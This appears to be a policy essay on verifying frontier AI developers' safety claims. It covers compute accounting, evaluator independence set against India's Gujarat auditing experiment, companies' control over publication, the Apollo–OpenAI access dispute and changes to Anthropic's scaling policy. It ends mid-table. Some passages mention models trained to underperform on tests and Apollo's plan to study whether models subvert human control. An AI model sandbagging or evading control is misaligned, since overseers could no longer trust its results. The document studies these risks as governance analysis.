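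On frontier models, evaluators can already use the tests that need only a model's answers, by comparing the answers an official account gets with those ordinary accounts get, as in covert testing. Harmless prompts are enough, but both versions must have their normal safeguards on, because comparing the product with a version that has its safeguards off would raise an alarm even if the developer were honest.

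A failed test is a reason to ask questions, but it does not prove fraud. Zhang and colleagues' test flagged 14 of 15 pairs of services that offered the same model, because of real differences in compression and software. Even an honest company tested every month at a 5% false-alarm rate has about a 46% chance of failing at least once in a year, so an evaluator should repeat a failed test before accusing anyone.

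### Looking for undisclosed models

Testing a declared model cannot show that the developer has no others. An auditor can look for undeclared models through compute accounting, which means tracking what the developer's chips were used for. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes the basic method. The auditor adds up the declared computing it has verified, subtracts the total from what the chips could have done, and checks whether the remainder is enough for a hidden training run.

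Suppose a developer has 10,000 chips, which provide 21.6 million chip-hours over 90 days. The developer declares 13 million for training, 5 million for customers and 3 million for research, which leaves 0.6 million. That is far too little to train a second model of the same size. But if modifying an existing model takes 5,000 chip-hours, the developer could use the remainder to do it 120 times. Compute accounting is therefore much better at detecting a large new model than a secretly modified version of a declared one.

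The auditor also has to check the declarations, for example by re-running random parts of the work. Even honest figures may not match the theoretical total, because chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory. A run that needs 10²⁵ operations on paper may use 1.5 × 10²⁵. A dishonest developer could falsely claim such repetition to hide another run. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes using sensors outside the chips to estimate how long the chips were active, which would give the auditor a figure independent of the developer's logs. These checks don't cover chips the auditor doesn't know about, including rented ones.

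In June 2025, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rated compute accounting as moderately feasible and less than a year away. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues still considered AAL-3 and AAL-4, the audit levels that depend on such monitoring, out of reach. Accounting for all of a frontier developer's computing is still only a proposal.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) makes a more ambitious proposal to build the accounting into the hardware. A tamper-proof case would enclose each AI chip and a second processor that can see the data and instructions going in and out of the chip. Opening the case would erase the secret key that the device uses to sign statements. By combining reports from many devices, a developer could prove that it had trained no model above a certain size on them, without revealing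 what it had trained.

Petrie and colleagues think the devices could plausibly also verify that nobody had trained a model to underperform on tests, which none of the methods above can do. But they consider this very difficult to do without exposing private details of the training. They also expect that early versions of the devices may have to compromise on security, and a developer could still train an undisclosed model on chips that lack the device.

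## Who selects, pays and edits the evaluators

Somebody has to run sealed plans, secret questions and identity checks, and the developer usually decides who. A third-party evaluator is outside the developer's control by definition, but the developer may still influence its verdict by selecting it, paying it, setting the scope of its work, controlling its access or approving what it publishes.

A company whose model solves 52 of 200 hazardous tasks could still get a pass in several ways. It could choose an evaluator known for weak elicitation, or hint to a strict one that next year's contract may not be renewed. It could also exclude hacking from the evaluation, provide the model only two days before the deadline, or delete the score from the report.

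An evaluator can be independent of a developer in some respects but not others. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes the company's terms for outside testers at that time. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a newer arrangement, in which Transluce staff will spend six weeks inside OpenAI from early December 2026, reviewing OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour. GAO did not need any company's permission for its covert chatbot tests.

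| Power | OpenAI's 2025 terms | Transluce's pilot at OpenAI | GAO's covert tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selecting the evaluator | OpenAI | OpenAI, which also approves each embedded staff member | Nobody at the companies |
| Paying | OpenAI offers payment; some evaluators decline it | Transluce takes no fee; OpenAI supplies computing, devices and workspace | Taxpayers |
| Setting the scope | OpenAI coordinates the topics; evaluators use their own methods | The two sides, by agreement | GAO |
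| Controlling access | OpenAI | OpenAI, which rules on every further request | The companies, but only by closing accounts |
| Approving publication | OpenAI, in writing | Transluce, but OpenAI can request redactions, and results on internal-only models stay private | GAO |

GAO is the closest to fully independent, but it saw only what an ordinary customer sees. Transluce will read the raw reasoning of at least one internal-only model, but in return it depends on OpenAI for almost everything except funding.

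Non-profit evaluators are most independent in their funding. METR relies on donations and has never accepted funding from AI companies, though it uses a significant amount of free computing on their models. A company therefore can't pressure METR by threatening to withhold payment, but it can still threaten to withdraw access to its models.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how much these powers matter comes from pollution control. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) tested what happens when auditors stop depending on the firms they check. The Indian state of Gujarat required many industrial plants to hire a private auditor, who measured the pollutants in their chimneys and waste water and reported to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

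The researchers worked with the regulator and 473 plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly picked 233 plants for a reformed system, which ran for two years, and left the other 240 under the old rules. The reform had four parts:

1. A random draw decided which auditor went to which plant.
2. Auditors drew their fees from a central pool, at a fixed rate that covered the measurements and left a modest profit.
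3. Independent engineers returned to a random sample of plants and repeated the measurements.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with the engineers'.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a form of air pollution. Repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit, where a false reading would make a plant appear compliant without being suspiciously low.

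Under the reform, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one, which suggests that the incentives, rather than the auditors' character, made the difference. Pollution from plants under the reform fell by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other group, a modest average drop that came mostly from the dirtiest plants.

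The experiment doesn't show which part of the reform worked, because every plant in the reformed group got the whole package. Random assignment may have mattered most, since an auditor could no longer win repeat business with a lenient report. Or the repeat measurements may have made false reports so risky that auditors would have behaved just as well with the plants still paying them. The bonuses began a year after the rest, but their effect can't be isolated either, because auditors had also had that year to learn that the engineers did come back. A government that copied only the pooled payment would have no experimental evidence that it works alone.

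### Copying the reform for AI

Pooled payment would be the easiest part to copy. Developers could pay a levy, perhaps in proportion to how much computing power they use, into a fund that hires evaluators at fixed rates. Brundage and colleagues estimate that their most limited grade of audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, so ten audits would cost $3 million to $6 million.

Random assignment is also simple in principle, but it needs a supply of interchangeable evaluators. Gujarat had hundreds of plants and an established trade of auditors who measured the same few pollutants. Only a few organisations can test a frontier model well, and they specialise, so SecureBio and Irregular could not easily do each other's work.

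The repeat checks are the hardest to transfer to AI evaluation. In Gujarat, an engineer could put a probe in the same chimney and get the true reading. A second evaluator that repeats a test on the same frozen model can expose an invented score. But if both teams use weak prompts, they will agree on a score that is too low, and paying them for agreement would reward their shared mistake.

Inspectors of medical laboratories partly address this problem by sending the laboratories samples whose contents the inspectors already know and checking the results. Somebody could likewise give an AI evaluator a model with a known success rate of 26% on a set of tasks, without disclosing the rate. If the evaluator reported 17%, that would reveal weak elicitation or bias. This applies the positive control that Kaur recommends to the evaluator. Bonuses could depend on how close the reported rate is to the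 known one, which would penalise exaggeration as well as leniency.

The law in Gujarat also prevented plants from refusing an audit, whereas AI developers can often turn evaluators away. In September 2026, Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to the AI Security Institute. Later that month, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described a second refusal by Anthropic and mentioned reports that OpenAI might follow. OpenAI did give the institute GPT-6.2 Astra in November, but choosing evaluators by lottery is of little use if the developer can refuse the one selected.

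### Control over publication

OpenAI's 2025 terms required evaluators to get written approval before publishing their work. OpenAI said it reviewed publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and pointed to reports by METR, Apollo Research and Irregular that were published after such a review. But it defined confidential information broadly, to include the outputs of unreleased models, the evaluator's own work product and the terms of the contract. An evaluator that unsuccessfully disputed a deletion might therefore have been unable to tell readers which rule had been applied.

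In September 2026, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence" a few days later. In October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that both companies had been seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish, citing two anonymous sources familiar with the talks.

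Those people said the companies feared that embedded evaluators would carry secrets to rivals. One of them said the measures under discussion included having company employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that it approves reports from new evaluators, and OpenAI defended redactions as a way to protect confidential information. Anonymous sources deserve some caution, but in these answers the companies concede that they keep some control and mainly dispute its purpose.

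The worry about secrets is genuine, and it also makes the power hard to limit. Another person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that information the companies consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with information needed to judge a model's risk. METR encountered this problem in its October assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The company said its redactions removed information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That description could fit most of the interesting evidence in a report about what accelerates AI development.

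METR had negotiated the right to reveal that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It used that right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know how much the findings rest on hidden evidence, which they would not know if the contract itself had been secret.

Other safeguards take very little effort. In its pilot with four companies, METR sent them a draft one week before publication to notify them, not to seek their approval, and made minor edits in response to comments. After reviewing part of Anthropic's February risk report, METR published both its original review and an updated one, and recommended the original. Anyone who suspects that Anthropic persuaded METR to change its view can compare the two.

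Delaying the publication of a finding can have the same effect as deleting it. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors, published in September, include time to fix problems before findings are published. This is normal practice for security flaws, because publishing a flaw early helps attackers. But security researchers usually set a deadline, often 90 days. Without one, a company could cite unfinished fixes to hold back an awkward result until after the launch.

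### Apollo Research's dispute with OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced its first embedded assessments, in which staff from Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would work with the company's internal systems. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the protocols for these assessments cover scope, disputes, conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and publication. Transluce said its access was not comparable to the "employee-like" access being discussed publicly.

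Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow scopes, that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) adds that if an employee not on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

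The list of approved employees matters a good deal if the company is dishonest, because a company can prepare a folder of documents and ten employees but can't easily prepare everyone. An employee who has to go through the company to reach an evaluator is unlikely to report that somebody deleted 13 successes.

In early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained publicly that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) notes that OpenAI's announcement had promised access to selected unreleased models, versions saved during training, training data, monitoring systems and researchers who could explain them. OpenAI's Mark Chen called the complaint a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo". He said the company was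 disappointed by an attempt to influence its decisions during talks, which were still going on as of 5 December.

Outsiders can't settle who is right without the full agreement and the messages that followed it. The word "selected" in OpenAI's promise can be read narrowly, and "initial" in Chen's reply suggests that more access may come. But if Meinke's description is accurate, the access can't support the assessment Apollo Research announced. Apollo had planned to find out whether training encourages models to subvert human control, whether tests can elicit such behaviour, whether it happens when the company uses models internally, and whether a model's reasoning would reveal it. Access to one part of one model's training would help mostly with the first question. Nightingale reached a similar verdict in a memo. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety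 Pilot* (2026), its researchers thought the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding.

Apollo could complain because it had insisted on the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work. Complaining was still a risk, since OpenAI will decide whom to invite next time. An evaluator that needed the income and had no such right might have accepted the narrower scope and written a truthful report about one part of one model's training, which OpenAI could have cited as an independent assessment.

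### What companies do with the findings

An independent evaluator can report honestly without changing anything. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, led by Stephen Casper, examines 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. It identifies 1,120 findings about frontier models and classes 211 of them as adverse findings about a particular model or developer that might pose a credible hazard by the developers' own published standards.

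The researchers found no specific and proportionate company response on the public record for 154 (86%) of the 179 findings that met their criteria for significant risk. A response counted only if the company documented a definite measure, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model, and credited the finding for it. The researchers also found that governments had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings in policy to some extent, but only one case involved binding action.

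The 86% is the share of warnings with no documented response, which may include flaws that a company fixed quietly or fixed without saying who had reported them, as well as warnings it ignored. Companies sometimes have good reason to keep quiet about a security repair. But a silent repair leaves the same public record as doing nothing, so the possibility of one can't reassure a reader who doesn't trust the company. A duty to answer each serious finding by a set date, followed by a retest, would show whether the company had fixed the flaw. The Belfer Center researchers point to food, drugs, energy, transport and finance as industries with formal arrangements of this kind.

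The promises of autumn 2026 mostly concerned access, and Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) is about how to ensure that such access produces useful results. An evaluator could spend four months inside a company and conclude that it "saw no cause for concern", without giving any test, pass mark or figure that anyone could check. Irene Solaiman, policy chief of the AI company Hugging Face, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

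Evidence from Gujarat supports this view. Auditors under the old rules had the access they needed to measure chimney emissions, and they still reported what the plant owners wanted. Even a willing evaluator may verify little of what it sees. When METR reviewed an Anthropic report on sabotage risk in 2025, it had to assume for many claims that the company was answering in good faith. It added that its practices "would not be robust to a developer trying to game the review".

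### Evaluators with interests of their own

An evaluator that hopes for repeat business has a financial stake in its verdict, even without a bribe. If it charges $400,000 per assessment and hopes the same company will hire it for the next five models, $2 million of its future income depends on that company's goodwill. OpenAI says it never makes payment contingent on an assessment's results. This rules out a bonus for a pass, but OpenAI can still hire a different evaluator next time.

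An evaluator's other business interests can matter more than its fee. In 2000, Enron paid the accounting firm Arthur Andersen about $25 million to audit its books and another $27 million for other services. The accounts turned out to be fraudulent. Anthropic's rule is that AI evaluators should not hold equity in, or depend on, the company they evaluate. One of its evaluators is Accenture, a consulting firm that agreed in December 2025 to form a business group with Anthropic to bring Claude to large companies. Accenture is too big to depend on Anthropic, so it can satisfy the rule, but it still gains when customers trust Claude. Hugging Face, with which Anthropic was in early talks about evaluation, may be biased in the other direction because it hosts openly available models that compete with Claude.

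People also move between developers and evaluators. Miles Brundage led policy research and preparation for advanced AI at OpenAI before he founded AVERI (*Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, 2026). METR's founder, Beth Barnes, also used to work at OpenAI. Former employees know where a company keeps records that could embarrass it, but they may go easy on old friends, or be harsh because they left unhappily. Moves in the opposite direction may be more worrying, because an evaluator who hopes for a much better-paid job at a developer has a reason not to annoy it.

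Shared funders make a group of evaluators less varied than it looks. METR, for example, receives support from the AI Security Institute and also works with it. This doesn't make either of them dishonest, but their agreement counts for slightly less than agreement between two fully separate evaluators.

Critics of AI safety research also say that some evaluators are ideologically committed and expect catastrophe so firmly that they will find signs of it. METR says that humanity could lose control of AI systems, and people who think the danger is imaginary probably don't apply for jobs there. Its donors include Longview Philanthropy and Effektiv Spenden, which have ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people regard AI as one of the greatest dangers to humanity.

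METR says accuracy and impartiality are its highest priority. It refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies or made at their direction, and promises to disclose in its assessments any conflict of interest it can't remove. Its record is also evidence against the charge of alarmism. In 2025 it published a randomised trial in which AI tools made experienced programmers 19% slower. It also accepted Anthropic's view that the company's July models had posed little catastrophic risk.

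An evaluator's belief that AI is dangerous matters more in forecasts and broad judgements than in hacking tests. In a hacking test, the belief probably makes the evaluator try harder, which improves elicitation, and sceptics can check the record of any success. Forecasts and broad judgements can't be checked in this way. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence on Anthropic's research had several plausible interpretations, and that both organisations were unsure how to put it together. When evidence is this ambiguous, the prior beliefs of either the evaluator or the developer can decide the conclusion.

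### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Conflict it reduces | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | Developers choosing lenient evaluators; evaluators angling for repeat business | The developer can give any evaluator too little access |
| Pooled funding | Payment by the company under test | Whoever runs the pool can favour friendly evaluators |
| Several evaluators | Reliance on one mistaken or captured team | Teams with the same methods, funders or access can make the same mistake |
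| Publication rights fixed in advance | Deletion and delay of awkward findings | The developer can label a damaging fact a trade secret |
| Cooling-off periods | Hopes of a job; loyalty to former colleagues | Friendships and informal promises |
| A body that audits the auditors | Careless or slanted evaluation | The industry may come to influence the body |

Random assignment and multiple evaluators work well together. Suppose five evaluators are qualified to test a company's model, and two of them use such weak elicitation that they would pass it. If the company chooses its own evaluator, it can make sure it passes by picking one of those two. If one evaluator is drawn at random, the company's chance of passing is 40%. If two are drawn and either can fail the model, the chance falls to 10% (2/5 × 1/4).

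The same rule makes false alarms more likely. If one of the five evaluators exaggerates, a draw of two will include it 40% of the time, and a safe model may fail. An evaluator that reports a danger should therefore have to show the successful runs to a reviewer who can repeat them. An evaluator that reports safety can't offer comparable proof, so its report should never override a danger that the reviewer has confirmed.

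Publication rights are the easiest remedy to adopt, because both sides only have to sign better terms before the evaluator has found anything. The terms could set a deadline for the developer's comments, list the kinds of information it may remove, and let the evaluator state its conclusion and describe every important gap. METR and Transluce have already won some of these rights. A neutral referee could decide whether something is a trade secret. Under Transluce's agreement, disputes go to OpenAI's executives and then to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted report. Transluce says the committee is independent of the company's management, but it is still part of the OpenAI group.

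Cooling-off periods shrink an already small pool of skilled evaluators, many of whom learned their trade at a developer. Barring people from assessing a former employer for a year or two would keep more of them available than barring them from the field. The rule that Reuters described against working inside two companies at once protects secrets, but it also stops a team from comparing one developer's practices with another's and leaves the evaluator more dependent on a single company's goodwill.

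Accounting offers a model for overseeing auditors. After Enron's collapse, the US Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects samples of audit firms' work and can punish them. Brokers and publicly listed companies fund the board through a compulsory fee, and the federal securities regulator appoints its members, so no single company can choose its inspectors or cut off their funding.

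Nothing comparable appeared to exist for AI evaluators by early December 2026. The closest is AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum that Transluce will use to document the conditions of its work at OpenAI. Readers can use that kind of documentation to spot a weak arrangement, but they have to trust that the evaluator left nothing out. An inspector could compare the documentation with the contract and the drafts, and send the evaluator models of known ability to see what it misses. To check the evaluator's work on a real frontier model, the inspector would also need access to that model, which the developer could still refuse.

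## Commitments in frontier safety frameworks

When an evaluation finds a danger, the developer still decides what to do about it. Developers publish frontier safety frameworks partly to show that they have limited their options in advance.

Most frameworks rely on if-then commitments, in which the developer promises that if a test shows a model has ability X, it will put safeguard Y in place before going further. The company with the 200 hazardous tasks could promise that if its model solves 40 or more, it won't release the model until its filters have withstood 1,000 hours of attacks by outside experts. If the filters keep failing, the company has to keep waiting, so a strict if-then commitment can require a pause.

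A promise like this is a credible commitment if it passes four tests:

1. The company states in advance what will trigger the promise.
2. Outsiders can see whether the company has kept it.
3. Somebody other than the company judges whether the trigger has occurred and whether the company has responded as promised.
4. The company loses something if it breaks the promise or rewrites it.

"40 or more successes" on a test is a clear trigger, while "a serious increase in risk" is open to argument. Outsiders can see when a company launches a model, but not whether its staff are already using it. If those staff also judge the test result, they can decide that 13 of the successes didn't count. And if the company can raise the limit from 39 to 60 after the test without consequence, the rest of the commitment does very little to constrain it.

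It is hard to forbid rewriting a framework altogether, because some of its thresholds will turn out to be badly chosen. Unlike a preregistered plan, which only has to last for one test, a framework has to last for years.

### The rise and removal of Anthropic's pause commitment

Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI. The policy paired levels of ability with sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Anthropic would pause if a model was about to reach a level of ability before the matching safeguards were ready. Version 2.2 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described this as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable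 of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards.

Even the 2023 version of the policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions, but only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024, it could do so if any other developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Because several companies were racing one another, this was much more likely to happen than an extreme emergency. If Anthropic loosened its restrictions for this reason, it would also press the US government to act.

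| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Promises a pause if safeguards aren't ready |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Widens the exception; replaces tests specified in advance with an argued case that the model is far enough from the threshold |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Drops a promise to define the tests for each safety level one level ahead |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Removes sophisticated insiders from the thieves that ASL-3 security has to stop |
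| 3.0 | February 2026 | Removes the pause commitment; adds the roadmap and Risk Reports |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | States that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it sees fit |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | Gives the Long-Term Benefit Trust powers over external review |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | Rewrites the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Rewrites the threshold for automated research; lets fewer employees see the full Risk Reports |

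Some of these changes were conveniently timed. Version 2.2 took effect the same month Anthropic first released models under ASL-3. Anthropic argued that criminals were more likely to trick a model into helping them than to steal it, so having a few employees who could steal the model added little risk. This argument is reasonable, but a company about to miss its own standard could have made the same one.

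On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating the work of a junior researcher. It added that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgements than it would like. Crossing the threshold would have obliged Anthropic to make a full case that it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing goals of its own. Two weeks later, Anthropic removed that threshold in version 3.0 of its safety framework and kept only a more demanding one. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6.

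Version 3.0 separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. For example, protection against theft by the best-resourced states moved to the industry recommendations, which Anthropic "cannot commit to following" unilaterally. Existing safeguards stayed in place.

### Was removing it a broken promise?

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic, defended it by arguing that if one careful company paused while the others carried on, the least careful would set the pace of development, and the careful one would lose its influence and its ability to do safety research. He said the old rules had also distorted Anthropic's work. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger hugely expensive safeguards or a pause, so staff had a reason to find that it hadn't. He also pointed out that Anthropic had always called the policy a living document,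 and that his own earlier writing on if-then commitments had discussed escape clauses and treated the commitments mainly as a route to regulation.

Critics replied that they had expected Anthropic to adjust the safeguards as it learned more, not to drop the required response from its if-then commitments. One said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company even if it later wanted to act otherwise. Others said people had made career decisions because of the promise. Karnofsky conceded that it had been easy to get the impression that the policy was binding, and that Anthropic was responsible for it.

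Karnofsky's argument about the text is stronger than the critics', because the policy included both the exception and a procedure for changing it. But credibility depends more on how people understood the policy, and the critics have the stronger case there. A company that benefits from a strict reading when it recruits staff and reassures governments should face some penalty when it later adopts a loose one. Anthropic did lose some trust, but evidently not enough to make it keep the promise.

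Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to view it more favourably. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they preferred an honest policy to a promise that the company would use the exception to avoid keeping. But they pointed out that a pause would have shown the world that a leading developer considered the danger serious, whereas a report in which the company admits to a high risk and then justifies going ahead would attract much less attention. They also worried that other companies would copy the weaker promise without copying the new reports.

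### How a strict threshold can corrupt the evidence

Karnofsky's point about incentives applies to any developer that grades its own tests. For example, a company might stand to lose $5 billion if caught cheating and have a 5% chance of being caught, which makes the expected penalty $250 million. That is more than the company would save by cheating to avoid buying $50 million worth of better filters, but less than it would save by cheating to avoid a pause that costs $1 billion. Committing to the pause instead of the filters, without making detection more likely, therefore gives the company a financial reason to rig the test.

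A flexible promise weakens that motive but leaves the company free to ignore a bad result. Suppose 100 companies each have a model like the one in the example, which would pass an honest test about 2% of the time. Under a strict promise, half of the companies whose models would fail rig the test. About 51 models pass, and the other 49 stay off the market. Under a flexible promise, only one in ten of those companies rigs the test. About 12 models pass, and the public learns that the other 88 are dangerous, but their developers can still release them.

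With these invented figures, the flexible promise keeps more dangerous models off the market only if developers voluntarily hold back more than 56% of the models they report as dangerous (49/88). It produces much better evidence whether or not they do. The safer model, whose true success rate is 14%, is only about twice as likely to pass as the dangerous one under the strict promise, but about eight times as likely under the flexible promise. Better evidence is most useful if a government or the public can act on it when the developer won't.

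The company could weaken its motive to cheat without giving up the promise by spreading the consequences over several thresholds. It could promise further testing at 30 successes, stronger filters at 40 and no release at 80. A model that solved 52 tasks would then need stronger filters but could still be released, so the company would gain much less by hiding 13 successes. Anthropic's policy mentions that earlier thresholds with lighter consequences may be sensible for automated research, but does not set any. The other approach is to have somebody else run and grade the test, so that the people who stand to lose from a bad result no longer produce the result.

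### What replaced the pause

The latest version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026. Under the policy, the company maintains a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic says it will openly grade its progress against these goals, but it does not consider them hard commitments. It may change them, but says it will try not to lower a goal simply because it can't reach it.

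The goals can be fairly specific. In February 2026, Anthropic set a deadline of 1 January 2027 for building an internal method to find ways around its biological and chemical weapons filters. The method had to do at least as well as all the outside participants in its bug bounty programme, who are paid for finding such flaws. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records the goal as completed on 6 October. The deadline and the standard were public in advance, which is more than many safety promises offer, but Anthropic also ran the comparison and judged the result.

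Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months. They cover all its public models and any internal ones that it thinks pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. In each report, Anthropic has to estimate the remaining risk, explain why the benefits justify it, and describe any safeguards that it changed or failed to maintain. If it defends a decision largely by arguing that competitors are creating similar risks anyway, the report needs approval from both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps appoint the board. Otherwise, the chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision.

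Anthropic must get an outside review of a report only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version is too heavily redacted for readers to judge its conclusion. A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the threshold for automated research, and only the company's leaders, its board or the Trust can declare a report too heavily redacted. The terms of a compulsory review are good, because reviewers see almost everything, comment on the redactions, and may publish anything except confidential information. Anthropic has also commissioned voluntary reviews, but on weaker terms, since it could have vetoed the one by Jurkovic and colleagues.

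Version 3.2 gave the Trust the power to demand a review of any Risk Report and to approve the choice of reviewers, which makes it the closest thing in the policy to an outside judge. The Trust had not demanded a review by the time Anthropic published its August report, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The board must consult the Trust before changing the policy but doesn't need its consent. According to Mowshowitz's reading of the company's stock market prospectus in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

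Anthropic's new policy retains two promises to delay development, both of which depend on its competitors. Anthropic will delay if it has a clear lead in developing a highly capable model and can't yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if every competitor with such a model can make that argument and Anthropic's safeguards are worse than theirs. The new policy replaces the old one's strong initial safeguards, which Anthropic could lower if its rivals were careless, with weaker ones that it will raise if its rivals are careful.

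### Moving thresholds

The thresholds have continued to change. Until May 2026, the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons covered models that could "significantly help" a capable group to develop them. It now covers models that can "functionally substitute" for the scarce experts such a group would otherwise have to recruit. The Next Web reports that in August, Anthropic said its models might give relevant groups significant help but did not meet the new threshold. Those models may well have met the old one.

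Anthropic says the new wording better reflects the threat it is worried about, and it discloses the change in a separate section near the start of its *Risk Report* (2026). Crossing the threshold would have committed the company to apply its existing protections to more kinds of request and to advise policymakers about the threat, but would not have forced a pause. Still, a reader who doesn't trust Anthropic can't tell whether it changed the wording to describe the threat better or to suit the results it had already seen.

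The threshold for automated research looks more objective because it includes a number. Anthropic considers it met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI doubles the rate of progress or Anthropic expects it to. If models would normally improve ninefold in a year, doubling the rate means they improve 81-fold (9²) in that year. The doubling must also plausibly be due largely to automated research. Under version 3.4, a constant pace doesn't count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI.

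In August, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the unredacted report. On the ninefold baseline, that would be about a 76-fold improvement. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not yet crossed the threshold. The result is so close to the threshold that small choices about the baseline could determine whether Anthropic is judged to have crossed it.

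On 10 November, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. The day before, it had said that its newest public model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet it. The announcement came in an amendment to the company's prospectus, and Zinner found no separate notice in its newsroom or on its policy page. Readers also can't check the forecasts behind the decision, because METR could not discuss them.

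The policy did not require Anthropic to stop. At this threshold, Anthropic plans ambitious security research, more thorough tests of its models' behaviour, and comprehensive logs of its AI development that other AI systems search for signs of trouble. It also promises externally reviewed Risk Reports on this work. However, the separate rule on compulsory reviews applies to a model that has crossed the threshold, and Anthropic's announcement was about its pace of progress and unreleased models. A company that wanted to avoid a compulsory review could argue that no model had crossed the threshold yet.

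Anthropic did slow down later that month, though. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. It also adopted a trial rule of waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving later models. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models.

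These decisions support Karnofsky's side, since they suggest that a company can make a real sacrifice for safety without a rule forcing it to. But they do little to reassure someone who distrusts the company. Anthropic had not said in advance what would trigger a delay, outsiders can't observe when it would otherwise have started training, and it can resume whenever it likes. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei, the chief executive, still calls a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the company intends to publish a policy on the speed of development by that date. That policy could turn some of these choices into commitments.

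### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is closer to the original if-then form. A model rated High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one rated Critical also needs them during development. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels". When a model reaches one, the company makes a safety case and reviews it internally before release.

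| Test | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
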